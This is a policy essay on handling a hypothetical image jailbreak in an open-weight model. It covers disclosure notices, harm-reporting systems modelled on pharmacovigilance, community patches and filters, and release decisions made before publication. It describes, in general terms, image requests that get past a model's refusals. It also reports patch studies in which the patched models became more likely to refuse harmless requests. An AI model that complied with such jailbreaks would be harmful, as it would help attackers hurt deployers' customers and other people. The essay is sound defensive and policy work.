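In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the advisory comes out when a fix is ready, so users can protect themselves as soon as attackers learn of the flaw. The developer of a closed model can also cut off access. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts how Anthropic did this for public users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict who could use the model. Nobody could then use the jailbreak against the public service. The developer of an open-weight model has to publish the advisory while vulnerable copies are still running. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn against disclosing a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has patched it. Taken literally, that rule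 might prevent developers of open-weight models from ever publishing.

Even a vague notice gives attackers useful information. If the company states that image requests can get past its model's refusals, attackers know which kind of request to try.

But keeping quiet may not keep the flaw secret. SecurityWeek's *Some Medtronic Insulin Pumps Vulnerable to Hacker Attacks* reports that Medtronic identified the MiniMed flaw from earlier work by outside researchers, so some people knew about the problem before any patient received a letter. The invented company also learned of its flaw from outsiders, and another team could find it. Without a warning, the deployers would have no reason to act. Once warned, the insurer can filter the model's replies, stop accepting images until it has a filter, or switch to another model after testing it.

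A notice does more good than harm if it reduces the number of successful attacks. Suppose it multiplies attacks on deployers by *k*, a share *a* of deployers install a filter in response, and the filter stops a share *f* of attacks. If attacks are spread evenly across deployers, the number that succeed is multiplied by *k*(1 − *af*), so the notice helps if this is less than 1. In the invented case, 300 of the 400 known deployers installed the filter, so *a* is 0.75. If the filter stops 90 per cent of attacks, the notice helps these deployers as a group unless attacks more than about triple.

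The result changes if the company has missed many deployers. If another 1,600 never see the notice, *a* falls to 0.15, and a rise in attacks of only 16 per cent cancels the benefit. The calculation also leaves out people who run the model themselves to get harmful output, and a notice can only help them.

The company should begin by writing privately to deployers, which alerts few attackers. It should also tell other developers, through CERT/CC or a similar coordinator, so that they can test their own models. But 400 firms will not keep the secret for long, and deployers whom the company cannot identify will learn of the flaw only from a public notice. A sensible embargo on that notice would last weeks rather than months and end when deployers have a working filter, whether or not a patch is ready.

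### A notice for the invented case

The notice has to state how serious the flaw is, but developers have no settled scale for severity. Anthropic proposed one in 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily an attacker can use the jailbreak, and how easily others could discover it. A deployer also needs to know whether its own service is exposed. A service that accepts pictures from the public is at much greater risk from an image jailbreak than one that processes only its owner's scans.

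The entries below, like the case itself, are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | First notice. The company will issue an update within 30 days, or sooner if a patch is ready. |
| Affected versions | All versions released so far. An attached list gives the checksum of each file. |
| Known derivatives | The company tested the 200 most downloaded and found the flaw in 150, which it lists. Treat untested derivatives as affected. |
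| Problem | The model may comply with some requests in images that it would refuse in text. |
| Severity | High for services that accept images from the public. Lower for services that process only their own images. The company knows of no harm so far. |
| Interim measures | Filter the model's replies as well as users' messages. Turn off image input if the service does not need it. Test any replacement model for the same flaw. |
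| Remaining risk | The filter will miss some harmful replies, and the flaw remains in the weights. |
| Fixed version | None yet. Completion date unknown at present. |
| Contact | A staffed address for questions and reports of misuse, with a form to confirm which measures the deployer has taken. Please forward this notice to anyone to whom you have supplied the model. |

The notice contains no example images and no list of the requests that succeed. Publishers of derivatives might object that they cannot test their versions without examples. The company can test most of the 3,000 derivatives itself, starting with the most popular, because they are also public files. This would not require giving anyone the attack. For versions that deployers have trained privately, the company could offer to test a copy that the deployer supplies, or share the test material under a confidentiality agreement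 once it has confirmed who is asking.

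## The view that harms should be counted as drug regulators count them

In the invented case, the company states in its notice that it knows of no harm so far. This is less reassuring because the company has no way to find out. Drug regulators use a system called pharmacovigilance, in which they collect and analyse reports of harm from medicines already on sale. A similar system for AI models would not repair flaws, but it would show developers, hosts and regulators which ones are hurting people, so that they could decide how urgently to act.

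### Risks that appear only in use

Drug companies test medicines on far fewer people than eventually take them. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, write that unexpected side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate before a drug goes on sale, especially in groups that took little part in the testing. Their example is COVID-19 vaccines, for which reports to a US database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The discovery led to a warning and to new dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

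*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for AI. Some risks are "known unknowns", such as a model's behavior in a sensitive setting that its developer has thought of but cannot reproduce. Others are "unknown unknowns", such as a capability or use that nobody foresaw. Companies that fine-tune a model can also accidentally weaken its safety features. Regulators know less about these risks than developers do, and developers do not always publish their evidence. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a shorter brief by three of the same authors, compares AI with social media, where platforms had no duty to report harms systematically and policymakers noticed them only after crises.

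The argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. A developer can test before release whether a particular image attack works, but not how many people will try it, which services they will choose or what they will do with the output.

### The reporting system that Gailmard and colleagues propose

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety, and compared the design of 11 systems. They recommend starting with a short list of serious events that companies must report, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. A broad list would bury the important reports under trivial ones. The agency in charge would review the list regularly and add events as its capacity grew.

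The main AI developers would be legally required to report these events, while downstream companies and members of the public could report voluntarily. To encourage honesty, a safe harbour in the law would protect companies from punishment if they reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent. Similarly, people who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gain some protection against penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. Gailmard and colleagues also want agencies to share reports with one another and give outside researchers anonymised data. Where a suitable reporting system already exists, they would extend it, so a failure of AI in a medical device would be reported to the FDA.

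They place the duty on developers because developers understand their systems best. But the developer of an open-weight model sees very little of how people use it, and the insurer in the invented case would learn of an attack on its service long before the developer did. A reporting law would therefore have to cover at least the larger deployers as well, or it would produce few reports about open-weight models.

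### From a single report to a withdrawal

In 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, Congress required US drug makers to show that their products were safe before selling them. Amendments in 1962 also required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

The basic document is the individual case safety report. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, explain that a company must file one when a case has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. Company staff decide whether the reaction is serious, check whether the drug's label already mentions it and ask the reporter for missing details. The FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public.

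Staff then code each report, because doctors describe the same reaction in different words. They choose terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary that arranges reactions in a hierarchy from broad to specific. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), a computer cannot screen the reports without a scheme for classifying both reactions and products.

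The coded reports go into large databases, such as the EU's EudraVigilance. Analysts there generally pool reports by active substance, so cases involving different brands of one drug count together. They then judge whether a problem affects every product containing the substance or only some.

Next, analysts look for signals. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information suggesting a new link between a drug and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that is likely enough to be worth checking. Many signals turn out to be false when checked.

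To validate a signal, assessors remove duplicate reports and read the remaining cases. They ask whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it ended when the patient stopped the drug, and whether something else could explain it. In the EU, a national authority or an appointed expert has 30 days to decide whether a validated signal should go to a specialist committee. The committee weighs the reports alongside trials, published research and other evidence. A company that finds a problem too urgent for this procedure must notify regulators within three working days.

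If the risk is real, the mildest response is usually to add a warning to the label. Regulators can also write to health professionals or advise against giving the drug to certain patients. In the worst cases, they suspend or revoke the drug's licence.

Determining whether the product caused a harm would be easier for open-weight models than for medicines. Ball and Dal Pan write that deciding whether a drug caused a reaction still depends mainly on expert judgement, since nobody can rerun a patient's illness. An investigator who has the picture, the user's text and the exact weights can repeat a jailbreak as often as necessary.

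### How analysts find a signal in the reports

The usual statistics compare a product with everything else in the database. One of them is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose that *a* of the *n* reports about a product name a certain harm, and that *c* of the *m* reports about all other products name it too. Then

PRR = (*a* / *n*) / (*c* / *m*).

If 20 of 1,000 reports about one product involve the harm, compared with 50 of 10,000 reports about all other products, the harm's share of reports is four times as large for that product (a ratio of 0.02 / 0.005 = 4). The calculation includes only people who reported something, so it doesn't show that the product is four times as dangerous.

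*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common set of conditions for a signal. There must be at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which measures how far the figures differ from what chance would produce. The example easily meets these conditions, with a chi-square of about 30.

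Now suppose the product is an open-weight model and the same reports are spread across 20 derivatives with different names. Each derivative has 50 reports, one of which mentions the harm. An analyst who treats each derivative as a separate product finds no signal.

| | Pooled under the base model | Each derivative separately |
|---|---|---|
| Reports naming the harm | 20 of 1,000 | 1 of 50 |
| Same harm, all other products | 50 of 10,000 | 69 of 10,950 |
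| Reporting ratio | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Chi-square | About 30 | About 0.1 |
| Signal | Yes | No |

The ratio for each derivative is still above 2, but each has only one report, which is below the minimum of three. The other 19 derivatives also now count among the "other products", which makes the harm look less unusual than it is.

It is better to pool reports by base model, as drug regulators pool them by active substance, than to accept a single report as a signal. EMA warns that very low thresholds can overwhelm assessors with false signals. Pooling requires knowing which base model each derivative came from. Drug regulators also analyse combinations of active substances, which provides a precedent for handling merged models.

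Pooling does not help with a flaw that many developers share. EMA's method assumes that most other products in the database do not cause the harm. If every model in the example had the flaw, the other products might account for 200 harm reports in 10,000. The ratio would then be 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, and the harm would look normal. This could easily happen with image jailbreaks, because different developers' models can have the same gap in their safety training. Analysts would also have to watch the number of reports over time. EMA describes ways of doing this but notes that publicity can also raise the number, so a public warning about a jailbreak could itself lead to more reports.

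### How much drug regulators miss

Most adverse drug reactions never reach the databases. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and estimated the share that had not been reported to the authorities. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent.

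Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where the median share that went unreported was 80 per cent in the five studies that compared them with all reactions. In hospitals the median remained at 95 per cent. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, that occurred in Canada over six years. The country's monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of them.

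If people under-report every product and harm equally, the reporting ratio stays the same but the counts fall. When 94 per cent of cases go unreported, it takes about 50 cases to produce the three reports that a signal requires. Under-reporting is also unlikely to be equal, since people report more when a problem is in the news.

Even after a report arrives, regulators can be slow to act and may disagree. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and medical literature for drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median gap between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reactions to newer drugs were reported sooner, but earlier reporting did not lead to correspondingly faster withdrawal.

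Of the 462 products, 43 (9 per cent) came off the market worldwide and 179 (39 per cent) in only one country. African countries withdrew the fewest, and Onakpoya and colleagues infer that harmful drugs probably stay on sale longer there. In 71 per cent of cases, the best evidence for withdrawal was case reports, so reporting led to important decisions despite its faults. A drug regulator can at least stop legal sales in its own country, whereas people can download an open-weight model from a host in another country.

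### How people count harms from AI now

Several public databases already record AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Gailmard and colleagues classify reporting to the AI Incident Database as voluntary and find no formal legal protection for people who report incidents.

These databases are still far from pharmacovigilance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants from government, industry and universities. It cites research showing that each incident database uses its own criteria, so nobody can simply add the counts together. Participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, that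 organisations have little incentive to report, and that it is unclear whether to report a model's behaviour in the same place as an ordinary security flaw. The report collects experts' opinions and does not measure how many incidents go unrecorded.

Relying on news stories is a particular problem for jailbreaks. A journalist may write about a chatbot that gives shocking advice to a child, but is unlikely to hear that someone used an insurer's photo tool to get instructions for a fraud. An analyst who calculated a reporting ratio from news stories would partly be measuring which companies interest journalists. Reporting tools such as FLARE-AI avoid this bias by taking reports directly, but they mainly collect flaw reports, which show that an attack is possible, not that it has harmed anyone.

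One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Rao and colleagues add that developers, hosts and deployers each have only part of the information needed for monitoring, and they list who should do it as an unresolved question.

### Who could report on a privately run model

A report about a jailbreak would need the same four elements as a drug report, with a victim in place of the patient. Neither the person who uses the jailbreak nor the victim is likely to file a complete report. Someone who uses the jailbreak at home knows which model produced the output but has no reason to tell anyone. The victim of a fraud planned with the model's help has good reason to complain, but may not know that a model was involved, let alone which one.

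Reporting systems can cover harm from deliberate misuse. EMA tells assessors to consider reactions from misuse, abuse and overdose, and drug abuse or dependence was among the reasons for 52 of the 462 withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. But people who abuse a medicine often harm themselves and may see a doctor, who can report the case. Misuse of a model usually harms someone else, and no professional routinely sees both the victim and the model.

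Supporters of reporting can reply that deployers, hosts and victims would still supply much of the information. This is convincing for attacks on services. The insurer may have a record of the picture, the reply, the time and the model version, so it could file a nearly complete report. A cloud company that runs open models for customers might notice the same attack on several of them. A site that offers weights for download could put a reporting form on each model's page. Victims could report what happened to them even if they could not name the model. An increase in such reports would show that a type of harm was growing, but not which developer ought to act.

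But deployers have reasons to stay silent. A report might expose them to lawsuits, although a safe harbour would help with this. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that companies cannot legally share activity logs containing personal data without consent. Deployers could reduce this problem by reporting monthly totals instead of the logs.

The totals would also help with another weakness. Nobody knows how many people use an open-weight model, and download counts are a poor substitute for that figure. The reporting ratio can be calculated without it, but estimating risk requires it. Ten reports would be alarming if a hundred people used the model, but much less so if ten million did. Gailmard and colleagues name missing usage figures as the first limitation of their proposal.

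The number of requests a deployer handles is a better measure of use. A small group of deployers could closely count both requests and attacks, much as the researchers in Hazell and Shakir's review looked intensively for reactions in particular hospitals and practices. The results would describe those deployers well but might not apply to others.

### Counting harms in the invented case

The company should act without waiting for anyone to be harmed. EMA's definition of a signal includes evidence from experiments, so the outside team's tests would be enough to start an investigation. Reports from users could then show whether attackers were exploiting the flaw and whether the company's response was working.

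The company would ask anyone reporting harm to name both the derivative and its base model. If 12 deployers each reported one attack on a different derivative of the same base model, the company would see that all 12 reports concerned one family of models.

It could also get useful figures from the filters that 300 deployers have installed. Suppose 60 of them agree to report each month how many image requests they handled and how many replies the filter blocked. In the month before the public notice, they handle 10 million image requests and the filter blocks 500 replies, or 50 per million. In the month after it, the rate is 90 per million. If blocked replies are a fair guide to attacks, the rate of attacks has risen by 80%. Staff should check a sample of the blocked replies, because a steady number of false alarms would make the increase look smaller than it is.

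This gives the company an estimate of *k*, the increase in attacks, which it had to guess before publishing. On the earlier assumptions, three-quarters of the 400 known deployers have a filter that stops 90 per cent of attacks. With *k* at 1.8, successful attacks on this group are now 1.8 × (1 − 0.675), or about 0.59 times their previous level. If another 1,600 deployers never saw the notice, the figure for all 2,000 is 1.8 × (1 − 0.135), or about 1.56. In that case the notice has protected the deployers who received it but increased successful attacks overall, so the company should concentrate on finding the deployers it has not reached.

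It should also decide in advance what it will do if the figures worsen, since drug regulators did not reliably act faster when they received reports earlier. For example, it could commit to advising every deployer to turn off image input if the rate of blocked replies passed 150 per million.

A falling rate would be harder to interpret. Attackers might have lost interest, or they might have downloaded the model and continued on their own machines, where no deployer's filter would count them.

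## The view that the open community can repair the model

The company in the invented case can recall its model, warn its users and count the attacks, but none of these steps removes the flaw from the weights. Supporters of open models argue that anyone who can download a model can also study the flaw, train a repair and publish it, so deployers need not wait for the developer. If the company had gone out of business, a community repair might be the insurer's only way to get a fixed model.

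### The case for openness

In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 AI specialists together in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report its conclusions in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, arguing that openness allows independent scrutiny and lets many groups build their own defences. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Deployers also keep control of their safety tools, so an unexpected update cannot disrupt their products.

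Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes a similar case. According to Microsoft, more than 270 organisations signed it, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that many teams can find and fix flaws in an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Three days later, NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which later drafted the SAFE reporting channel. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* calls for combining openness with strong safeguards, rigorous testing and rapid repair.

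Some of these companies have a commercial interest in open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) and Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, both point out that wider use of AI models helps NVIDIA sell chips. That does not make the argument wrong, but the alliance offers little evidence that the community can repair models. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff used an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions after closed AI tools had blocked the work. The staff were using the model to defend a computer system and did not have to repair the model itself. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* gives a more relevant example. It reports that the AI company Cognition evaluated models derived from open ones and showed that further training could reduce their risks.

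The comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. A programmer who finds a software bug can often locate the faulty lines, rewrite them and explain the change to others. A model's weights contain no such lines, so repairing a flaw means changing many numbers at once, usually by training, and then testing the model to find out what else has changed. Outsiders generally have to do this without the developer's original training data.

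The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats this as a reason for caution about releasing very capable models. Community repair increases the number of people who could make a fix, but the difficulty remains because each deployer still has to install it.

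### Four kinds of repair

The most thorough repair is a full new release. The developer retrains the model and publishes new weights, which deployers download to replace the old ones. This can change the model's behaviour more deeply than a small patch, but it does not fix existing derivatives, whose makers have to repeat their own training on the new base.

A trained prefix is much smaller. It is a short block of numbers that the deployer's software places before every request. It works like a standing instruction to behave safely, except that its numbers come from training and need not correspond to any words. The model's weights stay the same, so a deployer can remove the prefix if it causes problems.

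Another option is to add something to the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software can load alongside a model or merge into it. A weight difference is the result of subtracting the flawed base model from the repaired one, number by number. Anyone can then add that difference to a derivative:

patched derivative = derivative + (repaired base − flawed base)

Suppose one parameter is 0.80 in the flawed base and 0.70 in the repaired base, so the patch is −0.10. If further training raised that parameter to 0.95 in a derivative, the patch lowers it to 0.85. The derivative keeps the 0.15 its own training added and also receives the repair. This works only if the derivative still has the same arrangement of parameters as its base.

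Finally, a deployer can leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that checks requests, replies or both and is often an AI model itself. François and colleagues note that most closed models reached through a developer's service come with some filtering built in. People who build on open models have to assemble their own from tools that often duplicate one another or do not work together. The supply of filtering tools is improving. In August 2026 the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight safety classifier that handles more than text, according to NVIDIA. Such a filter can work with any derivative, however much its maker has changed the weights.

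### A prefix that restored refusals

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tested trained prefixes on text models. They trained each prefix first to reproduce a safer model's replies, then to favor those replies over the flawed model's own. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the prefix file was 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model. Training the prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 96 for the safer model.

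In the test most relevant to jailbreaks, the researchers further trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to make them too compliant. The models then gave unsafe answers to between 68 and 70 per cent of 320 harmful requests. Adding the prefix reduced this to zero, while a plain written instruction to be safe reduced it only to between 28 and 57 per cent. The prefixes also stopped three kinds of text jailbreak that had always worked on the unpatched models, even though their training had not targeted those jailbreaks.

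The perfect scores should be treated with some caution, because the researchers used the same AI classifier to select training examples and to judge the results, which favours the patch. They also measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a model's replies are to another language model. In all three pairs, the patched model and the safer model had the same perplexity to four decimal places, which is odd for different models and a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

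With this method, an outside team could make a patch without the original developer's help. Whoever makes the prefix needs only the safer model's written replies, not its weights, and the safer model can come from a different family. When the researchers used Aya-23, a model from another developer, to teach Llama-2 to avoid toxic language, the patch worked better than one based on a safer version of Llama-2.

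### Why a patch may fail on a derivative

A patch that subtracts 0.10 from a parameter may repair the base model but not a derivative. Suppose, as a simplification, that the flaw disappears only when the parameter falls below 0.75. The patch lowers the parameter to 0.70 in the base, which is then safe, but only to 0.85 in the derivative, which is still vulnerable. In a real model, each parameter's effect also depends on billions of others. Heavy retraining may have changed so many of them that the patch does nothing, or damages something the derivative has learned.

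Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, show how badly repairs can go. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful examples and then tried to restore its refusals. One patch they tried, RESTA, is the base model's weights minus those of a deliberately unsafe copy. TRACE is their own adapter. The table gives the percentage of replies to harmful requests that were safe.

| Harmful training | No patch | Weight difference (RESTA) | Adapter (TRACE) |
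|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 18 | 99 | 100 |
| 500 examples | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 1,000 examples | 11 | 8 | 100 |

The weight difference worked after the lightest training and failed after the other two. The three sets differed in content as well as size, so the amount of training may not fully explain the result. On Qwen3.5-9B, the study's other model, the weight difference never raised the figure above 10 per cent.

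TRACE did better because the researchers prepared it for derivatives that had changed. They gradually corrupted a copy of the base model with harmful examples while teaching it ordinary tasks. At each step they trained the adapter to restore refusals without reducing the model's performance on those tasks. In one comparison, an adapter trained only on the original base raised the share of safe replies from about 10 to 16 per cent, while the full method raised it to 100 per cent. One TRACE adapter then served every derivative of the same base. When derivatives had learned a useful task and harmful behaviour together, at least 94 per cent of their replies to harmful requests were safe after patching, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its previous level.

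However, Li and colleagues designed TRACE for a company that trains customers' models on its own servers, adds the adapter itself and never releases the weights. For a downloaded model, someone would have to persuade each deployer to add the adapter, and attackers could study it as closely as they liked.

*Safety Direction Adapter* is closer to the situation of the invented company, because it tested models that other people had already published. The method starts with the aligned base model, which still refuses harmful requests. The researchers compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and extract a direction, *v*, a list of numbers scaled to length 1 that represents the difference. They then change selected weight matrices *W* as follows:

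*W*′ = *W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

Where a layer originally produced the output *y*, the patched layer produces *y* + λ(*v*ᵀ*y*)*v*. The part of the output that lies along *v* grows by the fraction λ, and the rest stays the same. In the main tests on small models, λ was 0.2, so the patch made that part 20 per cent larger. The researchers could apply the patch without further training the model, and could reuse one patch for a family of derivatives.

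The gains were much smaller than in the other two studies. Across eight public variants of Llama-3.2-1B, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the original aligned model's 55.8. Three of the eight got worse overall when the researchers also counted cybersecurity misuse, needless refusals and general ability. RESTA, the weight difference that failed in the harsher tests above, raised the safety score of the same variants by 5.9 points, so a simple patch may help with ordinary derivatives even if it cannot undo deliberate harmful training.

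These scores are also uncertain. Three AI judges labelled each reply, but all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of replies. When a single judge replaced the majority vote, an apparent gain in safety sometimes became a loss. The results are good evidence that a shared patch can help some public derivatives, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

### Needless refusals and broken applications

A model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. Arif and colleagues did not measure how often their patched models refused harmless ones. Li and colleagues showed that TRACE preserved performance on ordinary tasks, but they left borderline requests to future work. These requests matter to deployers. For example, a customer of the insurer might photograph a bloodstained car seat, and the model should still describe the damage.

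Safety Direction Adapter found that needless refusals increased in all four model families in its main tests. The problem was worst among four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, the largest models in the study. On harmless prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals, their average refusal rate rose from about 59 to 67 per cent. Their safety score rose by 5.6 points, but their overall average fell slightly.

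Better patch design can reduce needless refusals. The researchers took two small derivatives that had done badly and made a new patch for each, using ordinary instructions as the harmless examples. Both derivatives then refused fewer harmless prompts than they had before any patch, though the safety gain for one fell from 4.6 points to 1.6. The risk of needless refusals is therefore a good reason to test patches on harmless requests and to try more than one version, but not to give up on patches.

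A patch can also break the product that depends on the model. In the TRACE study, one rival method cut a derivative's accuracy at writing database queries from 81 to 19 per cent, and another cut a derivative's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 40 to 2 per cent. Even TRACE failed when the researchers removed the ordinary tasks from its training. The patched model repeated a few tokens, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 68 to about 25 per cent.

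Arif and colleagues found milder damage. Their patch against toxic language barely changed the general knowledge scores of two Llama models, but it lowered Aya-23's score from 49.4 to 44.0 per cent. Aya-23's score on computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 per cent, so a deployer that used the model to answer such questions might reasonably decline the patch.

Patches that work individually may not work together, which is a problem when different teams in a community publish different repairs. On Llama-2-7B, a prefix trained only against toxic language reduced the share of test prompts that produced at least one toxic reply from 100 to 43 per cent. Training the same prefix to reduce gender bias and refuse harmful requests as well raised the share to 85 per cent. Averaging three separately trained prefixes was worse still, and left the model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests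 than with no patch. An open model would need maintainers who combine repairs and test the result, as many open-source software projects have.

### Repairing a flaw that works through images

None of the three studies tested a patch on image input, a serious gap because refusals learned from text carry over to images unreliably. The closest evidence is the earlier finding by D'Incà and colleagues that amplifying the text refusal signal in vision-language models made them refuse more unsafe images. This kind of repair can therefore extend to images, but the models also refused more safe ones.

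A shortage of tests makes this gap harder to fill. François and colleagues identify the lack of safety benchmarks for multimodal models as a clear weakness of the open ecosystem. Without a shared benchmark, two teams could each say they had repaired an image flaw but mean different things by "repaired."

The most worrying possibility is that a patch blocks the published examples but leaves the rest of the jailbreak class working. To check for this, patch developers should train on some types of jailbreak in the class and test on the others. Suppose the class includes five types of image attack, and a patch trained on three of them reduces their success rate from 60 to 5 per cent. If the other two types still succeed 40 per cent of the time, the patch works mostly on the types it was trained on. If they also fall to about 5 per cent, it has probably fixed more of the underlying weakness.

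More people could work on a repair if they had the attack images used in this test, but the developer has good reason not to publish them. It could share them with a few trusted teams, or keep them and test the patches that others submit. Either arrangement would bring in outside help, though from fewer people than supporters of openness have in mind.

A filter that checks the model's written reply does not need to recognise the picture that produced it, so it may stop new image jailbreaks as well as known ones. The text filter's success in tests of four dissimilar image jailbreaks is consistent with this. For now, there is stronger evidence for filtering replies to image jailbreaks than for patching the weights.

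### Repairs in the invented case

The company should therefore keep recommending the filter while it and outside teams work on the weights. It would share the attack images in confidence with the researchers who found the flaw and with two other teams. They would train a repaired base model, holding back some types of image attack for testing. They would also test it on harmless pictures, including unpleasant ones, to catch any rise in needless refusals.

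The company would then release the repaired base in full and publish the weight difference as a patch for derivatives. It has already found the flaw in 150 of the 200 most popular derivatives. Suppose the patch repairs 100 of these without noticeable damage, leaves 30 vulnerable and leaves the other 20 unable to do their main task well. The company could publish patched versions of the 100 where licences allow. The makers of the other 50 would have to repeat their training on the repaired base or find another patch, and users of those models would depend on filters in the meantime.

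Volunteers could extend this work to the 2,800 derivatives that the company has not tested. They could apply the patch, check that each derivative still performs its usual task, and submit the patched version to the company for testing against the secret images. The company should publish the failures as well as the successes, so that users don't install a patch that has already failed on their version.

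The insurer would need to run its own trial before installing the patch. If it handles 10,000 photographs a day and the patch raises needless refusals from 0.5 to 2 per cent, it will wrongly refuse 200 photographs a day instead of 50. It could send refused photographs to staff or wait for a better version of the patch.

The insurer should also keep the filter after installing the patch. If the filter stops 90 per cent of attacks, as assumed earlier, and the patched model refuses 80 per cent of the rest, 2 per cent of attacks will succeed. It should measure the two defences together, because an attack that gets past one may be more likely than most to get past the other.

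## The view that only decisions before release count

A filter or patch protects the insurer only after the insurer installs it, and people who downloaded the model to misuse it won't install either. Some researchers conclude that a developer's last reliable chance to prevent harm comes before it publishes the weights. They would ask the company in the invented case what it would have done differently if it had assumed from the start that its model's refusals would fail.

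### The argument from irreversibility

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, wants developers to release an advanced model's weights only when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. It also warns against waiting for clear evidence of harm, because by then the model will already have spread.

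This argument starts from the fact that a developer cannot close a model once it has published the weights. A developer that is unsure whether to release a model can wait and still publish the weights later.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks two of the available precautions near the top: removing dangerous material from the training data and running full-access audits. In such an audit, outside testers receive the weights and can retrain the model to bring out its worst behaviour, instead of only sending it prompts. The institute calls its ratings best guesses, and it took part in the main study of removing dangerous training data. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining tests of this kind before release.

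These researchers argue that nothing done later can make up for a bad decision to release a model, but none of them thinks such measures are worthless. The institute, for example, also recommends withdrawing and replacing dangerous models.

### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, turned this view into a procedure for the most capable open-weight models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones.

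A model is in the green zone if its risks are broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. The developer can then publish the weights in full, with documentation and a way to receive feedback. A model is in the yellow zone if its risks are tolerable only if the developer and the hosts take further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted researchers, or offer it through its own service while deciding about the weights. A model is in the red zone if it has crossed the threshold set for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer then suspends or postpones its release.

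If a developer discovers only after releasing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the framework states that "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Tse and colleagues identify hosts and deployers as the main remaining points of control, since they can check who their users are and monitor what those users do. But the framework sets no deadline for these responses and does not specify who should lead them.

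The zones help interpret the flaw in the invented case. If the company was right to put its model in the green zone, a new class of jailbreaks should not change the rating, because the rating already allows for versions with no safeguards. If the company had relied on the model's refusals to keep the risk tolerable, the discovery could move the model into the red zone.

### Releasing a model in stages

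Z.ai had tried a staged release three months earlier with its model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company announced it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners received access first. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests and published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

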